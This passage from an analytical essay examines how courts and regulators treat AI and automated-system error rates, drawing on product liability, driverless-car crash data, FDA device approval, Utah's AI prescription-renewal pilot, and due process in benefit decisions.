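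A failure rate can also help the injured person. Boston Scientific found that some of its pacemakers might fail early, and German health insurers sued the company for the cost of replacing them. According to Courthouse News, nobody had tested the original pacemakers before they were destroyed, so the insurers couldn't show that any particular one was faulty. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice whether a significantly increased risk in a type of pacemaker could be enough to treat each one as faulty, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* explains.

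In 2015 the Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers has a potential defect, a court may classify every device in the group as defective, even one that would have worked for another twenty years. It reasoned that patients with pacemakers are so vulnerable that they are entitled to a very high level of safety. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read the ruling as limited to life-sustaining devices, and applying it to an ordinary app would be a large step. But the reasoning would suit driving software quite well, because if one version fails abnormally often in heavy rain, every car that runs it has the same weakness.

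Claimants can also lose because of a failure rate, as happened in the High Court case *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018). The 312 claimants had artificial hips in which a metal ball moved against a metal liner. They said that metal particles had worn off and damaged the tissue around the joint, so that they needed another operation. They mainly argued that the hip's tendency to cause this harm was itself the defect.

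Mrs Justice Andrews disagreed. Every artificial hip sheds some debris and will eventually fail if the patient lives long enough, so the claimants' argument would make every hip defective. They had to show that the metal hip was materially more likely to fail within ten years than competing hips. According to the British Orthopaedic Association (2018), the court concluded that existing types had a ten-year replacement rate of 10–14% when the metal hip came out in 2002. Andrews was not persuaded that the metal hip did materially worse, so the manufacturer was not liable.

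That comparison took up a large part of a four-month trial. The court had to consider whether the patients differed in age, weight and activity, whether doctors had monitored the metal hips more closely and so replaced more of them, and whether a few surgeons with poor results had distorted the figures. The claimants had to prove their case, so any remaining doubt counted against them. Britain's Supreme Court later considered a comparison with existing products in a 2022 case about another metal hip. According to LawTeacher's *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd and another*, both sides accepted that the public was entitled to a hip no worse than the alternatives, and the patient lost.

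So a failure rate of more than one in ten was acceptable for hips, while the blood authorities were liable for every infected bag. The judges disagreed about the law, and Andrews rejected the claimants' reading of the blood case, which another judge had already criticised in the High Court's *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (2016). But the products also differed, since an infected bag was unlike the other bags, whereas the metal hips did what their design made them do. Andrews accepted that if a fridge explodes, a court can infer a defect without knowing what went wrong.

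AI errors include both kinds. Software that misses 10% of faint tumours resembles the hip, because doctors know that every available method misses some, and the sensible question is whether this one misses more. A driverless car that steers into a parked fire engine in daylight looks much more like the fridge. Neither the software nor the car need have an engineering fault. They differ in what people are entitled to expect of them, and an overall rate that combines both kinds of error does not help a court decide that.

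### The new European directive

The EU has replaced the 1985 law with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to govern earlier products. The new directive settles a long argument by treating software as a product, whether a company sells it inside a device, by itself or as an online service. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

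A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and the listed examples now include the product's ability to keep learning after release, its effect on connected products, and its cybersecurity. A manufacturer that still controls the product through updates can be liable for a defect that arises after release. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This could matter a great deal for software that monitors hospital patients for signs of sepsis, although a court need not treat every missed case as a defect.

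The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, adopt the pacemaker ruling. For products such as life-sustaining devices, a court should be able to find a unit defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It must also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. A car that mounts the pavement in clear weather has obviously malfunctioned, and a good fleet record would be a weak rebuttal, because a fleet can have a good record even if this car malfunctioned. Missing a faint tumour is less obviously a malfunction, since careful radiologists miss them too. The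 parties can therefore still dispute how to classify an error, now by arguing about whether it was an obvious malfunction.

The directive covers claims for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. If an algorithm wrongly stops someone's benefits, they cannot use the directive to recover the money, and discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. The defendant is usually the manufacturer, so a hospital that buys diagnostic software and uses it unaltered is not normally liable under the directive for a defect in it.

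### One driver with thousands of cars

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues for judging driverless cars by their overall record. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so he treats the fleet as a single driver with enormous experience. If a car crashed even though its software worked as designed, he would look at how well the software drives in general. He suggested that a design at least twice as safe as conventional cars in testing would be reasonably safe, if the manufacturer also warned buyers about the remaining risk. Federal regulators could adopt such a benchmark, which might preempt, or block, many lawsuits in state courts. He would keep strict liability for malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming bug.

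It makes sense to look at the whole record because preventing one crash can cause others. After any crash, an expert can find a software change that would have prevented it. But that change might make the car brake suddenly for shadows and cause two crashes elsewhere, which a jury that sees only the one victim will not notice.

Geistfeld wrote before any company had a large driverless record. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has one that can be tested, and it regularly updates a public comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

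| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, about 93% fewer than the 93 expected from the benchmark. All these counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

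Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal government. It takes the human rates from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human crash rates vary so much from place to place. The benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix.

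The most debatable adjustment is for unreported crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% below it. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it does not cover snow, because none of the cities gets much. There were only about 3 serious crashes against an expected 58, but that difference is too large to be due to chance.

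Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the same streets, and they comfortably pass Geistfeld's test. That is strong evidence for letting them on the road, but Waymo states that the comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### Better than a human, but not good enough

A design can be far safer than a human driver and still be defective, because the usual American test compares it with a better design. At Waymo's rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would have 67 injury crashes, compared with 377 for average human drivers. Suppose a software change costing $1 million would have prevented five of the 67, each causing an average of $500,000 in harm. The manufacturer would have saved $1 million by allowing $2.5 million in harm. A court could reasonably call the design defective even though the fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than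 human drivers would have had.

Under Geistfeld's benchmark, the manufacturer would have much less reason to make that change once its fleet had passed. But developers improve their software constantly, and it would be unfair to treat each improvement as an admission that the last version was defective. American federal courts guard against this by refusing to admit later repairs as proof of a defect, and the new EU directive has a similar safeguard. A victim therefore has to show that the better design was reasonable at the time.

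A Florida jury applied this kind of test to Tesla in August 2025. The case concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires a human to supervise it. In April 2019 George McGee bent down to look for his phone and drove his Tesla through an intersection at about 62 mph. He hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

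The plaintiffs argued that a safely designed car would have refused to run Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. Florida courts ask either whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under both tests, the question is what the car lacked, not simply whether drivers crash less with Autopilot than without it.

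Business groups supporting Tesla did make an argument about overall safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they say that huge awards will deter manufacturers from adding features that save lives, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that braking for hazards off the road would have led to collisions when cars stopped unnecessarily. The last point is the most relevant to a design claim, because it concerns what the missing feature would do across all uses. The first is a reason to change the law, but it does little to show that this car was safe enough without the features.

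In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That cut would reduce them to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in the summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Whatever the outcome, the case is a limited guide to driverless cars, because the jury put most of the blame on a human driver.

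### What a computer driver owes

Both Geistfeld's benchmark and the Florida tests treat a car's driving as a feature of a product. Some writers would instead treat it as conduct, like a person's driving. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues that a supplier should be liable only for negligence, not strictly, if it can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then examine what the computer did, much as it would with a person, and not its design. Abbott wants to encourage companies to automate wherever this reduces accidents.

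In Abbott's scheme, a good safety record earns the supplier a more lenient rule, but the supplier can still be held liable if the car did something careless. It is uncertain how much the supplier would gain, because Abbott assumes it would otherwise be strictly liable, and a court that treats the crash as a design problem will already be weighing risks and benefits.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also want courts to judge the driving, but for the victim's sake. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that a computer driver should owe other road users the same ordinary care that a human driver owes. If a car runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the manufacturer should pay, just as a human driver would. The cyclist would not have to find a flaw in the software, which could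 easily cost more in expert fees than her claim is worth. She could still sue over a defect in the product.

Their position follows from the rule that made the driver who forgot her mirror pay despite her good record, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to rely on its fleet's record. Defenders of the fleet approach can answer that the driver could have checked her mirror, whereas software can only do what its design makes it do. But the cyclist lost her protection when a company replaced the human driver without her consent. She may gain from safer streets overall, as everyone does, but this does not explain why she should pay for her own broken leg.

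The rule need not make good systems uneconomic. Suppose the car did something that would be negligent in a human in ten of the 67 injury crashes in the 100-million-mile example. The manufacturer would pay for those ten. The human drivers the cars replaced would have had 377 injury crashes and been to blame for many more than ten of them. The comparison would be less favorable to manufacturers if juries awarded much more against companies than against drivers, which manufacturers have some reason to fear after the Tesla verdict.

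The human standard also has a weakness. A computer can see in several directions at once and never gets tired, but it only has to match a human driver. It meets the standard even if it hits a child whom slightly better software would have avoided, as long as any human would have hit the child too. A design claim is better in such cases, so the two kinds of claim cover different errors.

### The child in Santa Monica

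On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

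Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using a model, it estimated that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, the human driver's car would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

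This is a much better reply than a fleet average because it concerns this child and this street. But the comparison is apparently with a human driver who is also doing 17 mph when the girl appears. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), reports that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared.

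A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a car brakes steadily, then

(impact speed)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × deceleration × (distance − starting speed × reaction time),

where the distance is how far the car is from the child when she appears. Waymo's figures give the effect of the human's slower reaction. Assume that the human could brake as hard as the Waymo did. Starting at 17 mph, she would have hit the girl at 14 mph, as Waymo says. Had she already slowed to 13 mph, she would have hit her at about 6 mph or less, and so would have done at least roughly as well as the computer.

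This shows that the comparison depends on what the human would have been doing a few seconds earlier, which a court considers when it asks whether a driver took ordinary care. The Waymo may not have been driving carelessly, since it was under the speed limit and many human drivers would have been going faster. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it issued its preliminary report in March.

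### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. Meeting the first aim takes more than beating the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. A fleet could improve on that average and make the roads safer without matching a careful driver.

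Waymo's comparison uses that average because nobody has reliable figures for how many miles unimpaired, attentive drivers cover, which the company says makes it hard to calculate their crash rate. A regulator applying the British test will therefore probably have to rely partly on simulations and decide, as in Santa Monica, how fast the careful driver was going to begin with.

The wording resembles the test for careless driving, where a court asks whether a person's driving fell below what it would expect of a competent and careful driver. A human can commit that offence with a single lapse, but the Act applies a similar standard to the vehicle's general level of safety. A vehicle counts as driving legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing traffic offences, so it can occasionally break a rule and keep its authorisation. The Act therefore uses an average to justify a system,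 though its comparator is better than most.

The British government has aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Injured people do not have to rely on the authorisation test for compensation. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer must generally compensate people injured in an accident that the vehicle caused while driving itself, even if nobody was careless and the vehicle was not defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the two companies can argue about the fleet's record after the injured person has been paid.

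## Does approval of a medical device settle what is owed to one patient?

In the United States, federal approval of a medical device can bar most of a patient's claims against the manufacturer. Whether it does depends on how the device reached the market, and most AI devices took a route that does not bar those claims. In Britain, authorising a self-driving car leaves an injured person's claim intact.

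Regulators use performance rates to justify allowing a device to be sold. American judges have disagreed about whether that justification should also excuse the manufacturer when the device harms someone.

### What the FDA decides

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with elastic bandages in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III. New Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer submits full reports of its studies. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The agency grants approval only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

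The FDA judges a medical device by its effects on a whole population of patients. It weighs probable benefits against probable risks for the uses described on the label, so it can approve a device that will harm some patients. Under a special procedure for rare conditions, it approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. Parents could reasonably accept those odds for a child who would almost certainly die without the pump.

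Most devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. For diagnostic software, this usually means comparing its sensitivity and specificity with those of an older product, often on stored scans. The manufacturer need not show that the device improves patient outcomes. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

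The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no older equivalent. As with premarket approval, the FDA weighs benefits against risks, but it usually accepts less evidence. It also sets "special controls", rules on matters such as testing and labelling that later devices of the same type must follow. Those devices can use the 510(k) route, with the first device as their comparison.

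An accuracy rate therefore means more after some FDA review routes than others. Premarket approval means the FDA has judged that the device performs well enough for its stated use, while 510(k) clearance means it has judged that the device performs about as well as an older one, which may never have had a thorough review.

### The catheter that burst

In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel's diseased coronary artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter inside it. Medtronic had warned on the label against using the catheter in arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and the last time it burst. Riegel went on life support and needed an emergency bypass operation. He and his wife Donna sued Medtronic under New York law, arguing that it had designed, labelled and manufactured the catheter badly.

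The catheter had premarket approval, and the 1976 law forbids states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that ordinary negligence and strict liability rules count as such requirements, so a New York jury could not hold Medtronic liable for selling the catheter that the FDA had approved.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, relied on the wording of the law, but he also defended the result. He argued that a jury sees the person a device has injured, while "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". Suppose a catheter saves 100 of every 10,000 patients who would otherwise die, and bursts in ten. A stronger balloon would burst in only two, but would be too stiff to reach some blockages and would save only 60. The FDA would compare eight fewer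 bursts with 40 more deaths. A jury hearing from one of the ten injured patients might consider only the burst.

This closely resembles Geistfeld's argument for judging driverless cars by their whole record, and it is a good reason not to let a jury redesign the catheter. It is a weaker reason to deny damages, because Medtronic could pay the ten injured patients and keep selling the better product. Scalia's answer was that courts award damages partly to change what manufacturers do. That is a serious worry if the awards are large enough to drive a useful device off the market, but it doesn't explain why those ten patients should bear the losses from a choice that was right for the other 9,990.

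Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought the majority had misunderstood why Congress passed the law. Several devices had failed badly, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that investigators had linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. Hundreds of women had already sued its manufacturer. Ginsburg found it hard to believe that Congress had responded by quietly taking away most patients' right to sue and giving them nothing in return. She thought Congress wanted to control states such as California, which had set up their own approval schemes. Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority because of the law's wording, but agreed with her about its purpose.

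She also pointed out that new drugs go through a review at least as rigorous as the one for devices, yet patients had been suing drug companies for decades. The Court kept this difference between drugs and devices a year later in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), when it let a patient sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved.

Most states let a manufacturer show the jury that it complied with regulations, and Ginsburg would have let Medtronic use its FDA approval as evidence of due care. The jury could still have found that Medtronic had not been careful enough.

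### Which claims survive

In an earlier case, *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr continue her lawsuit against Medtronic over a pacemaker that had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The FDA had checked whether the pacemaker was equivalent to an older one, but had never formally reviewed whether it was safe. A 510(k) review took the FDA about 20 hours on average. The federal rules that applied to the pacemaker were general rules for almost all devices, so Florida's negligence and strict liability rules did not conflict with anything the FDA had decided about it.

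Together, the two cases give patients the weakest rights against the makers of the devices that the FDA reviews most strictly, which are usually the most dangerous. This has some logic, because the FDA weighs a device's risks against its benefits before granting premarket approval, as a court does in a design defect case, while a court may be the first to weigh them for a device with 510(k) clearance.

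| Claim | After premarket approval | After 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The design should have been safer | Barred | Usually allowed |
| The label should have carried more warnings | Barred | Usually allowed |
| The product broke the FDA's requirements | Allowed | Allowed |
| The doctor or hospital used it carelessly | Allowed | Allowed |

The Supreme Court has not ruled on De Novo devices, which fall somewhere between the two columns. A manufacturer can argue that special controls are specific federal requirements, so a state cannot demand anything different. That argument is weaker if the patient complains about something the special controls do not mention.

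Lawyers call a claim that the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements a "parallel" claim, because state law then adds nothing to the federal requirements. Such a claim can help a patient who received a faulty unit, but is of little use to one harmed by a device that worked as approved. The Riegels accused Medtronic of breaking federal manufacturing standards, and a judge ruled for Medtronic without a trial. Under an earlier Supreme Court case, *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients also usually cannot sue a manufacturer for deceiving the FDA. If a company exaggerated its software's accuracy in its application, the FDA could punish it, but a patient would need some other basis for a claim.

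Even premarket approval does not excuse the deployer. It protected Medtronic, the manufacturer, but would not have protected a doctor who ignored the label. A hospital that uses diagnostic software on patients outside the approved population cannot rely on the approval.

### How AI devices reach the market

More than nine in ten FDA-authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route, and very few have premarket approval, so their makers can seldom rely on *Riegel*. They can still show a court their test results, but only as evidence that the product was reasonably safe or that they took care.

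The public evidence behind an approval is often thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. Just over half of the summaries described a clinical performance study, and about a quarter stated that none had been done. Of the studies described, only about a third reported sensitivity or specificity, and fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women. A 60-year-old woman usually can't learn from these summaries how often the software misses disease in women her age.

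The FDA also leaves some medical software unreviewed. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on programs that advise clinicians, saying that it would not enforce the device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation, provided she can check the basis for it. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to get the FDA's agreement in advance to certain future changes to a device, so that they need not return for permission each time. These policies let developers improve software quickly, but they mean that a patient's care may involve a version that nobody at the FDA has tested, or a program that it never reviewed. The developer of an unreviewed program cannot use FDA approval as a defense, and ordinary negligence and product liability law apply in full.

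### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, causes blindness but responds well to early treatment. A system called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina taken in a primary care office and indicates whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor needs to look at the images. In 2018 the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine. Retinal Physician lists two competitors that now also have clearance.

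Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers treated its grades as the right answers. They could compare the system's results with these grades for 819 people.

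| | Disease needing referral | No such disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It had to exceed 85% and 82.5% respectively, targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand. The FDA therefore knew that the system might miss about one in eight of the people who needed a referral.

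The regulator had good reasons to accept a test that misses some cases. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the eye examinations that doctors recommend. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists using ordinary examinations found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by a similar standard. For a patient who would otherwise have had no examination, a test that finds 87% of cases is a great improvement.

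A patient who received an all-clear and later began to lose her sight needs a different figure, the share of all-clears that are wrong. In the trial, 25 of 581 all-clears were wrong, or about one in 23. The researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to include enough cases of disease. Among the other patients, about 19% had disease needing referral, and at that rate about one all-clear in 30 would be wrong.

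The seriousness of her disease also matters. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people in the trial, and the system flagged 37 of them. When the researchers added scans that can reveal swelling in the retina, they counted 51 such people, of whom the system had flagged 47. Most of the people it missed therefore had milder disease, which another examination a year later might well catch. But the software could make the same mistake about the same eye again. Someone whose advanced disease it missed has a much stronger complaint than the overall rate suggests, like the patient whose radiologist overlooked an obvious tumour.

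The trial is less informative about patients whose eyes are hard to photograph. Nearly half of the people the researchers could not analyse had cloudy lenses or lenses that staff could not grade, compared with a tenth of those they could analyse. The system rejected most of the poor images and gave no result, which is much safer than guessing. When tested in real clinics, it also found a considerably smaller share of cases than the 97% an almost identical system had found on a set of laboratory images.

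### Who answers for a missed case

The doctor who orders the test usually can't judge a retinal image herself, so an injured patient would face the problem Selbst describes, that nobody handled the case carelessly. The maker has responded by accepting liability for the system's errors. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* notes that it carries malpractice and liability insurance for the system. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, founded the company, now called Digital Diagnostics (2023). The review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that he and his co-authors have argued that the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for the harm it causes if staff used it properly and for its approved purpose. Providers would remain responsible for using it properly. If the AI only assists a clinician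 who can evaluate its output, the clinician would be liable.

This puts responsibility on the company that can improve the software, not on a family doctor who cannot tell when it is wrong. It also fits some lawyers' doubts about an older American rule, which usually lets a manufacturer discharge its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who are supposed to use their own judgement. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) cites an argument that this rule should not protect a manufacturer whose system makes the diagnosis while the doctor merely passes it on.

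But a company that accepts liability has not promised to pay for every miss. Its insurer pays when the company is legally liable, and a company held to a doctor's standard could argue that even careful readers miss faint disease. The patient would still have to prove that the system fell below that standard in her case. She would be much better off if the company paid whenever a wrong all-clear delayed treatment and damaged her sight. Such a promise might not be very expensive, because although about one all-clear in 30 may be wrong, few of those patients have advanced disease.

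### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs such as opioids.

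Doctronic says that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). Utah officials say that the analysis behind this figure helped them decide to go ahead, Medical Economics (2026) reports. According to the company's proposal, attached to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), researchers including Doctronic's two founders compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits, not prescription renewals. The treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis agreed in only 81%.

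The figure was a reason to think the system deserved a trial, but it is poor evidence about renewals. Renewing a drug is easier in one way, because a doctor has already chosen it, but the system must detect whether anything has changed since. The state's list includes vitamin D, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. A wrong renewal could kill someone taking flecainide but would seldom matter for vitamin D, so a heart patient could learn very little from a single rate covering all the drugs.

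Results from the first five months of actual renewals are more useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that Doctronic's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97%. For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would want more information about 65 of those, and neither doctor would approve about 22. The AI declined to recommend renewal in the other 28%, and doctors thought it too cautious in nearly a third of those.

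These figures count disagreements, not all of which are errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But the doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, two doctors could agree with it and all three would be wrong. In their May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, state officials considered whether to require access to the patient's existing medical record.

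Utah relied on doctors' checks as well as the rate. Under the agreement, a doctor must check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal after it goes there. After that, they review a sample of 5–10% each month. IT Brief UK instead describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a human doctor at any stage.

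In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. Officials refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason, and it did not depend on the 99.2% figure, but it will no longer apply once doctors review only a sample. A patient outside the sample will have the AI's questions, a pharmacist and the right to ask for a doctor, but no doctor will check her renewal unless somebody asks.

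Under the agreement, the state suspends some of its licensing rules for Doctronic and for doctors who act only as the named prescribers, but injured patients keep every legal remedy they had against the company. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said of possible harm to patients, "we will take the risk", and the company has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI.

Utah has thus used an agreement rate to justify a trial without letting it excuse an error. Doctronic also has no federal defence. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, but that is not premarket approval, so *Riegel* does not protect the company. A court would probably ask whether a reasonable doctor with the same information would have renewed the drug, and whether they would have asked for more information.

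In October 2026 Utah went further and let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). No doctor will have already chosen a drug for these patients, so the review has to catch a poor choice of drug as well as a change in the patient's health.

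## Does public law count errors person by person or across the system?

When the deployer is a government agency, people can also challenge its mistakes under public law, the rules on how the state must treat them. American courts count errors both person by person and across the system. Under the Constitution, they look at errors across a whole programme to decide how much procedure an agency must provide, and then require the agency to provide it to each person. Some federal statutes entitle every claimant to something, while others only set a target for the programme.

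### Eldridge's disability benefits

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled, partly because his back problem no longer severely limited his movement. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strain, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped after July. He could have had a hearing later, but he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

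In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. To decide how much procedure an agency owes, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of that interest, and how much other safeguards would reduce the risk;
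- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need. Decisions about them rest mostly on doctors' written reports, so the Court thought an oral hearing would prevent fewer mistakes than in welfare cases. A few disability cases depend on whether somebody is telling the truth, but the Court based procedural rules on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

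The test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Roughly, an agency must add a safeguard if

reduction in the risk of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard.

The benefits agency in the worked example flags 6,800 claims, 4,900 of them wrongly. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a family $500, and letting people reply first would cost $20 a claim and prevent half of the mistakes. The agency would spend $136,000 to spare families about $1.2 million, so it should let them reply. A full hearing at $1,000 a claim would cost $6.8 million and save families at most $2.45 million, so the agency could stop payments without one. Judges do not do this arithmetic literally, but the Court's test concerns the risk of wrongly depriving somebody, so the relevant error rate is the share of flags that are wrong, not the system's 95% accuracy subtracted from 100%.

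An average can also hide how badly a mistake hurts one family. The Court acknowledged that a worker might wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, but expected that many would have savings, other income or food stamps in the meantime. Justice William Brennan replied in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children had to sleep in one bed.

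### Two reversal rates for one process

Both sides in the case relied on accurate statistics about the same process. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of people who appealed after the state agency had reconsidered and confirmed its decision won. The government said the true reversal rate was 3.3%.

| Reversal rate | Successes counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | Appeals after reconsideration | People who appealed at that stage |
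| 12.2% | Appeals at any stage | Everyone who lost benefits |
| 3.3% | Appeals after reconsideration | Everyone who lost benefits |

If 1,000 people lost their benefits, at these rates about 89 would get them back when the agency reconsidered. About 56 of the others would appeal further, and 33 of those would win. The government left out the 89 because reconsideration took only about two months, but two months without income is still a loss.

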